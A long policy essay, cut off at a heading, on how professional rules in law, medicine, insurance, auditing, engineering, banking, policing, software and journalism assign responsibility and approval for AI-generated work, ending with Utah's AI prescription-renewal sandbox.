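Many professional rules make a licensed practitioner responsible for an AI's work without requiring that person to look at it. Suppose a law firm uses AI to write 1,000 debt-collection letters. If the rules require review, a solicitor has to read all 1,000. If they only assign responsibility, the solicitor can read just 50 but may still be disciplined for a mistake in any of the others. People easily confuse the two kinds of rule because a solicitor's name stays on the work under both. A firm can save much more money under a rule that only assigns responsibility.

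### Lawyers

American lawyers answer to state courts and licensing bodies, most of which base their conduct rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied that model to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on an AI's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. Lawyers also may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate for them.

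The appropriate amount of review depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. That is close to system-level approval, because the lawyer then relies on summaries that nobody has compared with the contracts. The ABA is stricter about court documents and expects lawyers to review the AI's analysis and citations before filing. The ABA's opinion is advice, and only the states can discipline a lawyer.

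English solicitors are in much the same position. In its August 2026 warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) told them, "You remain accountable for all work and advice delivered to clients". It asked for "a proportionate, risk-based approach" to oversight, which does not oblige a solicitor to read every output. Court documents are again the exception. After several lawyers filed AI-invented cases, the SRA told solicitors to make sure every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and supports their argument.

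The Law Society's October guidance also ties human involvement to risk. According to Rose, it suggests that solicitors treat AI output as sceptically as they would a trainee's work. Partners do not reread everything a trainee writes, so the comparison allows for selective checking. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, is more cautious. In May it told them to treat AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, as high risk (Taddia, 2026, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*).

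A solicitor must do more than accept the blame for delegated work. In *Mazur* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that staff who are not authorised to conduct litigation may carry out tasks for an authorised lawyer who directs and supervises them and stays responsible. The SRA rewrote its supervision guidance in June to match. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the regulator could act against firms where an unauthorised person effectively runs a case by making the substantive decisions or setting the strategy. Supervisors may in some cases need to be aware of every file, according to Taddia's *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* (2026). RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) adds that firms need evidence of their arrangements and of their reasons for choosing them.

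The new guidance also requires an authorised person to remain accountable when AI is used. If the SRA treated software like an unauthorised clerk, a solicitor who let it choose the strategy would be in trouble even if the strategy worked. The "very loose supervision" that Abbott found in English conveyancing would be hard to defend today.

In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), the law graduate Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that the regulator will care less about whether someone checked a particular output than about why the firm chose the system and what it knew of the risks. "Output checking is not a primary control", she writes. Her prediction fits poorly with the rules on court documents. But if she is right about other work, a solicitor who reads every draft but keeps no records could be in more trouble than one who tests the system and samples its output.

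A Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note that took effect in February 2025 bars lawyers from using generative AI to write the content of affidavits and witness statements. Anyone who writes a submission must verify that each authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not rely on AI alone to do it. These rules go further than the Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor’s guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which applies existing conduct rules to AI, including those on competence, supervision and the duty to the court. The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by the Legal Profession* (2025) takes a similar approach to the NSW guide.

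### Garfield AI

Garfield AI, an English law firm that the SRA authorised in spring 2025, is the clearest test of responsibility without compulsory review. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a reminder or a formal letter. If the debtor replies, it drafts a response. It can also issue a claim and prepare the documents for trial.

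The SRA spent eight months examining the firm behind Garfield before authorising it. The regulator said that Garfield takes a step only when the client has approved it, and that the system cannot propose case law, which language models are especially prone to inventing. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are "responsible for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong".

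Approval and responsibility therefore fall to different people. The client approves each letter and can tell whether the invoice and the dates are right, but probably chose Garfield because they don't know the law. The solicitors know the law and are responsible for the letter. But in its announcement the SRA refers only to "supervision and monitoring processes", with closer oversight in the launch phase, so a client could approve a letter that no lawyer has read.

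It is unclear how often a lawyer checks Garfield's documents. At the launch, co-founder Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, said he was looking at every document the system generated and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach". A year later he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checked documents written by a language model before they went out. He added that lawyers rarely changed anything, so the human "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Two months after that, Garfield won a trial, and Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work.

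The last two accounts conflict, unless the firm changed its practice in the meantime. Garfield's client, a freelance consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Garfield's work included witness statements. The Supreme Court of New South Wales would not accept a witness statement written by generative AI. In England, the named solicitors would be responsible for such a statement even if they had not read it.

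The SRA has also authorised LawFairy, which assesses people's eligibility under more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes. According to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026), LawFairy applies rules that its staff have encoded and uses generative AI only to help with the interface. The same facts should always lead to the same answer, so a lawyer can examine the rules once instead of checking each result. The rules can give a wrong answer when a case falls under an exception nobody encoded. LawFairy says it flags cases that depend on judgement, such as those about a person's credibility, for human input.

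Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas he was unsure whether complaints systems could handle disputes in which no individual lawyer had exercised judgement. Thomas found no other country that had authorised firms like these. India, for example, does not let non-lawyers own law firms.

### Therapists, insurers and doctors

Two American states require a licensed person to make or review particular health decisions. One is Illinois, which passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to produce treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional".

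The act bars AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist reads the transcript afterwards. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. It is aimed at services offered as therapy, so it largely does not cover someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about their depression.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve a treatment, because the act requires human review only for decisions that go against the patient.

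The duty to consider the patient's history matters because a doctor can easily sign a decision without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that licensed doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A Californian reviewer working at that speed could hardly claim to have considered anyone's history, although a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove it. Utah had to define meaningful review when it let AI renew prescriptions.

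At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy opposing autonomous or semiautonomous AI "as substitutes for physician review in coverage determinations". Read literally, the policy also covers favourable decisions, which California leaves to software. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a denial, and wants audits whenever a model changes significantly.

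AMA policy describes clinical AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight but doesn't specify that a doctor must check each output. The AMA has separately proposed a framework for licensing some AI functions. Neither binds hospitals or insurers unless legislators or regulators adopt it.

### Auditors and engineers

Auditors test samples and give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no significant errors, so an audit partner's signature has never meant that the partner checked every transaction. ISA 220, the international standard on managing audit quality, makes the partner responsible for the whole engagement. It requires the partner to review the records of significant matters and judgements, while more experienced team members review the work of less experienced ones. The standard also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other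 evidence gives reason to question it.

Countries differ in who signs an audit report. British company law requires the lead auditor to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs and names the lead partner in a filing with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Investors can look up the partner, but few are likely to.

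Audit regulators have focused more on the tools auditors use than on the partner's signature. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover software that analyses a company's transactions and picks out items for investigation. Auditors must consider whether those items point to a misstatement or to a weakness in the company's controls. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting the use of AI, along with a review of the six largest firms. The review found that the firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality, so partners who sign audits there must trust the tools without that evidence.

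In the United States, a licensed professional engineer has to seal the plans for many buildings and public works. Under the Texas licensing board's rules, the seal assures that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work. Direct supervision means personally making the engineering decisions, or personally reviewing and approving proposed ones before anyone carries them out. An engineer who uses AI therefore has to approve each engineering decision in the drawings, but doesn't have to redraw every line.

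The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which advises engineers but does not license them, applied a similar idea to AI in a hypothetical case from 2024. An engineer used AI drafting tools to design changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's failure to keep "responsible charge" of the work (the profession's term for direct control and personal supervision), not to the use of AI as such.

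Britain has no general equivalent of the seal, and anyone there may call themselves an engineer. The law reserves particular jobs, such as inspecting large reservoirs, for government-approved engineers.

### The rules on the four tests

Nearly all of these rules do well on two of the four tests of accountable oversight: the practitioner can be identified and has a licence to lose. California requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. The rules differ more on the other two tests, which are whether the approver has judged the case and whether they can refuse the output.

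| Rule | Must a licensed person review every output? | Where oversight is weakest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABA opinion and SRA notice | For court documents, yes. For other work, it depends on the risk. | Judging: a lawyer may rely on a summary without reading the contract. |
| Garfield's authorisation | The SRA announced no such requirement. The client approves each step. | Judging: the client can refuse a letter but may not know the law. |
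| Illinois therapy act | Yes, for treatment plans. | Judging: a therapist with a full caseload may skim the plan. |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for decisions against the patient. | Refusing: the reviewer works for the insurer, which saves money on each denial. |
| Audit partner's signature | No. The partner reviews significant matters. | Judging: software may decide which items reach the partner. |
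| Engineer's seal in Texas | Yes, for every engineering decision. | Refusing: a late redesign costs the engineer's employer money. |

Refusing to use AI may also become riskier. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, said that clients could sue professionals for negligence if they don't use AI. According to Rose, the Law Society thinks this would depend on whether a comparable, reasonable professional would have used AI, and the society knows of no current duty on solicitors to use it. If courts come to expect AI use, a solicitor might have to justify overriding a good system more carefully than accepting a bad output.

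### Why do the rules survive?

Three common explanations for these rules imply different requirements. If the rules exist to protect the public, they should require review where errors do the most harm. If they exist to protect practitioners' incomes, they should reserve paid work for licensed people whether or not that improves the work. If they exist so that a regulator has someone to punish, they should require a named practitioner and be less strict about whether that person looked at the output.

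California's insurance law best fits the explanation that these rules protect the public. It requires human review only when an insurer denies treatment, and a wrongly denied operation can harm a patient, while a wrongly approved one mostly costs the insurer money. But the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill, and doctors earn more when insurers approve more treatment. Because doctors and patients wanted the same thing, we can't tell from the law whose interest had more influence.

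Illinois is a more mixed case. Supporters of the act cited chatbots that posed as licensed therapists, a real danger to people in distress. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, also backed it. The act bans chatbots from therapeutic conversation however well they perform, but exempts peer-support groups even if they give terrible advice. A law meant only to protect safety would probably depend more on performance.

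There is no strong evidence that a licence guarantees better work. In a 2003 study of legal aid in England and Wales, Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr found that advisers who weren't lawyers generally did better work than solicitors. Specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing found that licensing raised prices, but most studies showed no improvement in quality. Most of this research covers routine services and provides little evidence about surgery or bridge design, but it does suggest that a reviewer can sometimes be competent without the profession's licence.

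The need for someone to punish explains the Garfield decision better than the other two explanations do. When the SRA authorised the firm, it accepted that software would do most of the work a junior solicitor used to do. A regulator trying to protect solicitors' incomes would have resisted that. But the SRA still required named solicitors. Nobody can discipline software, but in Ayinde, a 2025 case involving false citations, the court could refer a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators.

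That argument supports having somebody answerable, though not necessarily a licensed person. The SRA already regulates firms as well as individuals, and can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation. The threat of losing a licence is a particularly strong deterrent because the holder cannot easily earn a living in the same field without it, while a large firm can treat a fine as a business cost.

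The main reason for the duty to take responsibility seems to be that someone must be open to sanction, and the main reason for the stricter duties to review seems to be safety. Professional self-interest helps explain who lobbied for the rules and why some are broader than safety requires.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Critics argue that requiring licensed approval leaves many people with no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If they don't use unreviewed AI, their alternative is often to do nothing about the problem.

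Price is a major obstacle to requiring a solicitor to approve every letter. Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because pursuing them cost too much. If a solicitor billed at £150 an hour and took five minutes to check the formal letter, the check alone would cost £12.50, so a rule requiring one for every letter would end the service at its current prices.

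Some people manage without a professional. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct electricity meter. Human advisers also make mistakes. LawFairy's first satisfied client, a Swiss man, came to it because his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. He paid £149 for an assessment that identified the right one, and a solicitor then took the corrected application through to approval.

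The argument applies to therapy too. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults either to use a chatbot called Therabot or to wait. Depressed participants who used it saw their symptoms fall by about half on average, a bigger improvement than in the waiting group. A company could not sell that service as therapy in Illinois. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial supports a supervised chatbot more than an unsupervised one.

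Defenders of the rules reply that nobody knows how often cheap AI help goes wrong. A student who beats an energy company makes the news, but someone who loses a good claim because of bad AI advice may never find out why. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a Cambridge academic's review, which found that people measure AI in the justice system by its efficiency rather than by whether it helps anyone with a legal problem. People who cannot afford a lawyer are also poorly placed to notice a mistake, and a missed deadline or a refused visa can be hard to undo.

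Cheap legal help can also hurt poorer people when their opponents get it. Garfield works for creditors, and some of the people it pursues will be unable to afford a lawyer either. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that American courts had decided more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits by default, usually because the person sued did not respond. If claims become cheaper to bring, creditors may bring more of them. Young argues that defendants benefit as well, because the claims they receive are properly presented.

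The access argument is strong against requiring a practitioner to review every output when the stakes are low and clients can check the facts themselves. It is much weaker against requiring a practitioner to take responsibility, since Garfield charges £7.50 a letter with named solicitors and insurance behind it. A debtor who receives a wrongful demand from Garfield can complain to a regulator, whereas one who receives the same letter from a creditor using an ordinary chatbot can complain only to the creditor.

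## When do technologists become the approvers?

Technologists can become the approvers without any change in the law. A licensed practitioner can keep every legal right to approve an AI's work and still see very little of it. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on some contracts may rely on its summaries of the rest. Whoever decides how accurate the tool must be and which contracts a lawyer will still read has approved a class of outputs in advance. In a large organisation, that person is often a technologist.

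### Thresholds, queues and updates

Suppose a bank's software scores 100,000 payments a day for fraud risk. The bank has ten analysts who can each examine 50 payments a day, so a technologist sets the score threshold to send them about 500. If 300 of the day's payments are fraudulent and 200 of those reach the analysts, the other 100 go through without anyone looking at them. The technologist approved those 100 payments by setting the threshold.

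Now suppose the bank cuts four analysts. The remaining six can examine only 300 payments, so the threshold has to rise. If those 300 include 150 of the frauds, 50 more fraudulent payments go through each day. The software has not changed, and an analyst still has the final say on every payment that reaches the team. The manager who cut the posts may not realise that doing so also meant approving more fraudulent payments.

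If analysts see only the payments the software flags, the bank also will not find out which frauds it misses. The bank could have them check a random sample of cleared payments, but few of those are fraudulent. With ten analysts, a daily sample of 25 cleared payments would turn up a fraud about once every 40 days.

An approval also covers only the version of a system that someone tested, so whoever decides when to update it can make the approval out of date. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI medical devices lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, and its engineers decide whether each update has passed the tests.

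### Banks and their model validators

American banks have treated this kind of approval as a specialised job since at least 2011, when regulators issued SR 11-7, a letter of guidance on models. For example, before a bank relies on a credit model, which estimates how likely an applicant is to default, validators examine its data and assumptions and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. In the letter, the Federal Reserve called the guiding principle "effective challenge" and said it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

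Those conditions are close to three of the tests of accountable oversight. Competence lets validators judge the model, influence lets them reject it, and good incentives give them a reason to care if it fails. Under the 2011 guidance, validators should also generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use.

Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge, and the people who carry it out should still have expertise, independence and enough standing to change things. Banks have more freedom in how they arrange this. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting its use. According to the guidance, the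 quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it, though regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own.

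The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call AI, and the framework covers ordinary banking software.) The OCC (2026) tells examiners that controls could depend more on the harm a system might do and how much authority it has than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

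Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The framework requires neither, since it creates no new obligations for banks. The OCC drafted it with AI's help, and a footnote says that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content but doesn't identify that person.

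Banks also buy models from vendors, who may not share the code or data behind them. Validators can still check a vendor's predictions against results. However, a bank soon learns which borrowers defaulted but seldom learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The bank bears the loss from a default, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a mistaken rejection, so even a competent validator has more reason to look for bad loans than for mistaken rejections.

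### Police officers who interpreted an algorithm

People who did not build an AI system can still gain authority from it. The clearest evidence comes from Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva's study of a Dutch police station, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. They observed work there for 565 hours between 2016 and 2019 and interviewed 33 people.

Data scientists at the national police built a program that predicted where and when burglaries and similar crimes would occur. It divided the country into small squares and calculated a probability for each from 47 variables, such as average house prices and the time since the last burglary. The data scientists set the thresholds that determined which squares appeared on a map and in what colour. One local police manager told a colleague, "You lost me at http," and local managers never really used the map.

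The job of explaining the predictions went to intelligence officers, who until then had searched databases for other police staff, low-status work that required no technical knowledge. At first the officers copied out every prediction, which meant choosing from a menu 168 times to produce one weekly overview. The managers found the lists too long and wanted to know why the program predicted a crime.

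The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show this, but did not get one, so they investigated for themselves. Burglary victims who had been out all day reported a time range, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that the program probably counted the crime at the start of that range, which would explain why it predicted so many morning burglaries. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one.

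The officers then cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and removed predictions that made no sense to them. In the end they replaced the predictions with recommendations based on their own analysis of police data. One officer said the station's managers "always follow our recommendations", and that the officers no longer referred to the program. A manager still credited the program with giving direction to police work.

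The officers acquired the authority to approve or reject predictions without anyone granting it, because managers wanted a short answer and could not judge the program themselves. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman had already described the intelligence officer as a new occupational role in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*. Abbott would probably have called this workplace assimilation, since the officers' official position changed much less than their influence.

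The change may have been an improvement, because the officers knew the area and had found what looked like a real fault. But the study covers about 15 people at one station and did not test whether the officers' recommendations prevented more crime than the program's. The police therefore could not know whether the officers' judgement was an improvement or they had replaced one unchecked method with another.

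### Hospital AI committees

Many hospitals have committees that decide which AI tools their staff may use. Members usually include doctors, nurses, data scientists, lawyers and managers. Duke University's health system, for example, requires approval at several stages. Staff first compare a predictive model's predictions with what happens to patients, without acting on them. The model then has to show a benefit in a limited trial before the hospital uses it generally.

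A committee like this can refuse or withdraw a tool. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the program was raising too many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision.

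In another study of the same hospital, Wong and colleagues (2021) examined records from before the pandemic, using an alert threshold within the range recommended by Epic, the program's developer. The program missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it would have raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but interrupted staff more often. Doctors and nurses have to work with whatever threshold is chosen, and they can choose it only if someone measures the program's performance on their own patients.

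Not all hospitals test predictive models on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, most often supplied by the company that provided their patient records system. Of the hospitals using such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. At hospitals that had not done these tests, even a committee of excellent doctors would have had little to judge the models by except the vendor's figures.

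The number of doctors on a committee is therefore a poor guide to who approves its tools. If the data scientists choose the test, set the threshold and prepare the only report, the doctors are in much the same position as the Dutch police managers. Doctors keep more control if they decide beforehand what error rate they will accept and for which patients.

### Who approves AI-written code?

In software companies, where programmers need no licence, one programmer usually proposes a change and a colleague approves it before it joins the main code. Software can enforce this rule, and whoever configures it decides which changes need review and how many reviewers they need. When GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code, launched a coding agent in 2025, the developer who assigned the agent a task could not also give the required approval for its work.

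AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people are still involved in most changes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026), about 88% of the company's code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures involvement in writing the code, which is different from approving it. A programmer who redirects an AI agent halfway through a task has steered it, but may not read the finished code. A person may also have approved some of the other 12% after the AI finished them alone.

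Some companies have reacted to failures by moving approval up the hierarchy. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, told junior and mid-level engineers in its retail business to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had to do with the outages. Under the reported rule, the company treats seniority, like a licence, as evidence that someone can judge the code. But the company can drop the rule without outside approval, for example when senior engineers become too busy.

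A retailer has a strong incentive to catch faulty code, because it loses sales when its website goes down. The incentive is weaker when the faults mostly harm other people, for example by leaking their medical records.

### What editors approve

Journalists do not need a licence either, but the EU AI Act exempts reviewed text, which gives editors a reason to approve what AI writes. The interviews and tests in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* suggest that an editor can review a text as the Act requires and still miss a lot.

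The 16 people interviewed, who worked for media organisations in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, were mostly willing to let AI change an article's form, such as its length, language or tone, but they wanted to keep control of its meaning. Form and meaning are hard to separate. One radio producer pointed out that "they could open their shops again" hints at an earlier threat, while "they opened their shops again" is neutral.

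In one study, language models rewrote 12 articles for five kinds of reader. No version lost its article's main idea, but on average the versions kept only about 75% of the facts and qualifications that a researcher and a journalist had marked as essential. Instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points. An editor who skimmed one of these versions would probably find nothing wrong with it. If a newsroom produces a thousand versions of an article, as one manager expected, the editor will approve the original and leave the versions to the system.

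AI also affects a story before there is anything to approve. The researchers asked three AI systems a question that a published German investigation had answered. Two could not find the figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had the link to the investigation. An editor who checks the sources an AI found has no easy way to notice the ones it missed. This was one of a few cases chosen to show how omissions happen, so it doesn't indicate how common they are.

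In newsrooms, the journalist may act as the technologist. One interviewee used her own AI assistant at work because her employer's tool did not meet all her needs. She chose its settings, and her employer had little chance to examine them. Journalists still personally face the consequences of mistakes. Another interviewee described a colleague who had to leave her job after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. A reporter in China said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far."

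### The four tests

| Approver | Can they judge the case? | Can they refuse? | Can outsiders name them? | Do they bear a consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank validator | They judge the model and never meet the applicant. | Yes, if managers back them. | Rarely | Their employer may dismiss them. |
| Dutch intelligence officer | They knew the area but not the program's reasons. | Yes, in practice. | Unlikely | None is apparent. |
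| Hospital AI committee | Only if the hospital tests the tool on its own patients. | Yes, as Michigan's did. | Often only as a committee | Members share it. |
| Senior engineer | Yes, given time to read the code. | Yes, subject to deadlines. | Rarely, though the company has a record. | Their employer may dismiss them. |
| Editor | They judge the original, but not every version. | Yes, for the original. | Yes | They may lose their job and reputation. |

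Technologists are in a reasonably good position to refuse, sometimes better than a doctor facing a hundred drafts, because they can block a whole system before anyone depends on it. Their biggest weakness as approvers is that outsiders have trouble identifying them. A patient harmed because a sepsis alert never fired would struggle to find out that the alert had a threshold, let alone who chose it. Usually only the employer can punish that person, and the employer may have wanted that threshold.

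### Should AI engineers need a licence?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes regulating AI engineers as a profession, as doctors are. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have to complete some standardised training, demonstrate competence and follow technical and ethical standards written by their own profession. A professional tribunal could investigate complaints, and an engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to practise.

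Sharma's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that such errors would be malpractice in a licensed profession, and that engineers would hesitate to sell the product.

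The licence is also meant to help engineers refuse to approve a rushed release. Today, an engineer who objects can be overruled or replaced. If every qualified replacement also risked losing their licence, the company would find it harder to get around the objection. Sharma thinks this would shift power from companies to engineers, who know more about the systems than any regulator does.

Larson's comparison of engineers with doctors gives a reason for doubt, since powerful employers held the engineers back. Few software engineers have sought the existing licence, either. The body that sets American engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had sat it. Most employers did not require the licence, so programmers had little reason to get one. A law requiring it, as Sharma wants, would give them a reason, but it would not show that the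 exam tested the right things.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, argued that AI development lacked four things that medicine has: a shared aim, a long history of working out what good conduct means, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and the ability to hold its members to account. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient's health, while AI developers serve companies whose interests may conflict with users'.

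Mittelstadt was more sceptical of ethics codes than of licences. He thought it odd that states license doctors but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them, and suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems. He also warned against treating AI ethics as a matter of individual virtue when companies make so many of the decisions.

Sharma and the law professor Bryan Choi disagree about what to do while standards are immature. Choi has considered holding software developers to a professional standard in malpractice cases, but doubts that this would work for AI engineers, because their field has no agreed standards. Sharma sees the lack of standards as a reason to create a profession that will write them. Medicine developed many of its standards after licensing began, but a tribunal needs some standard to decide its first case. If it punishes engineers for choices that competent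 colleagues would have made, they will mostly learn to avoid risky projects or to document everything.

The proposal also leaves a gap where approval is moving fastest. A licence to build commercial AI products would not obviously cover a hospital analyst who adjusts the threshold on a product the hospital has bought, or a police officer who decides which predictions to pass on. Licensing everyone who configures an AI system would cover them, but also a journalist who configures her own assistant. A narrower rule could require a named person, licensed or not, to approve thresholds for high-risk uses, much as American laboratories have a named director who approves the rules for releasing results.

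### AI auditors

A separate group of technologists offers to check AI systems from outside. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will guarantee demand for their work by requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first such requirement in any American state.

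An auditor can decline to give a developer a clean report, but this makes the auditor an approver only if the report has consequences, for instance if a regulator acts on it or a hospital won't buy the system without a clean one. Otherwise the developer can release its model despite the criticism.

New York City's experience with a smaller audit rule is discouraging. Since 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary of it. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell which employers had nothing to audit and which ignored the rule.

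Accountants and technologists both have a claim to auditing AI. Accountants know how to collect evidence, stay independent of a client and write an opinion others can rely on, while technologists know how a model fails. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, began offering a credential in AI auditing to people who already held certain auditing or accounting qualifications, which favours accountants. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed AI auditors and recommended formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation.

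The developer usually pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, so a strict auditor may lose the client. In financial auditing, the PCAOB partly remedies this by inspecting audit firms, and it can fine partners or bar them from the work. AI auditing has no oversight as developed, and an auditor that passes an unsafe system mainly risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

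## What happened when Utah let a company's AI renew prescriptions?

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would help decide whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Doctronic, the company behind it, charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. An office in the state's commerce department had authorised the trial, and the board that advises the state on licensing doctors learned of it only after it started.

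### An office that can relax the rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and put it in the Department of Commerce. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator temporarily relaxes a rule for one company and supervises the result. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The office must audit the company and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

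The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot relax a rule unless the head of the agency that enforces it also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which is in the same department as the office. The Medical Licensing Board, most of whose members are doctors and physician assistants, only advises the division.

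In an interview for Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Zachary Boyd, who runs the office, warned about regulators getting stuck. His solution is the sandbox, because a trial produces evidence about whether a rule still makes sense.

### What Doctronic agreed to

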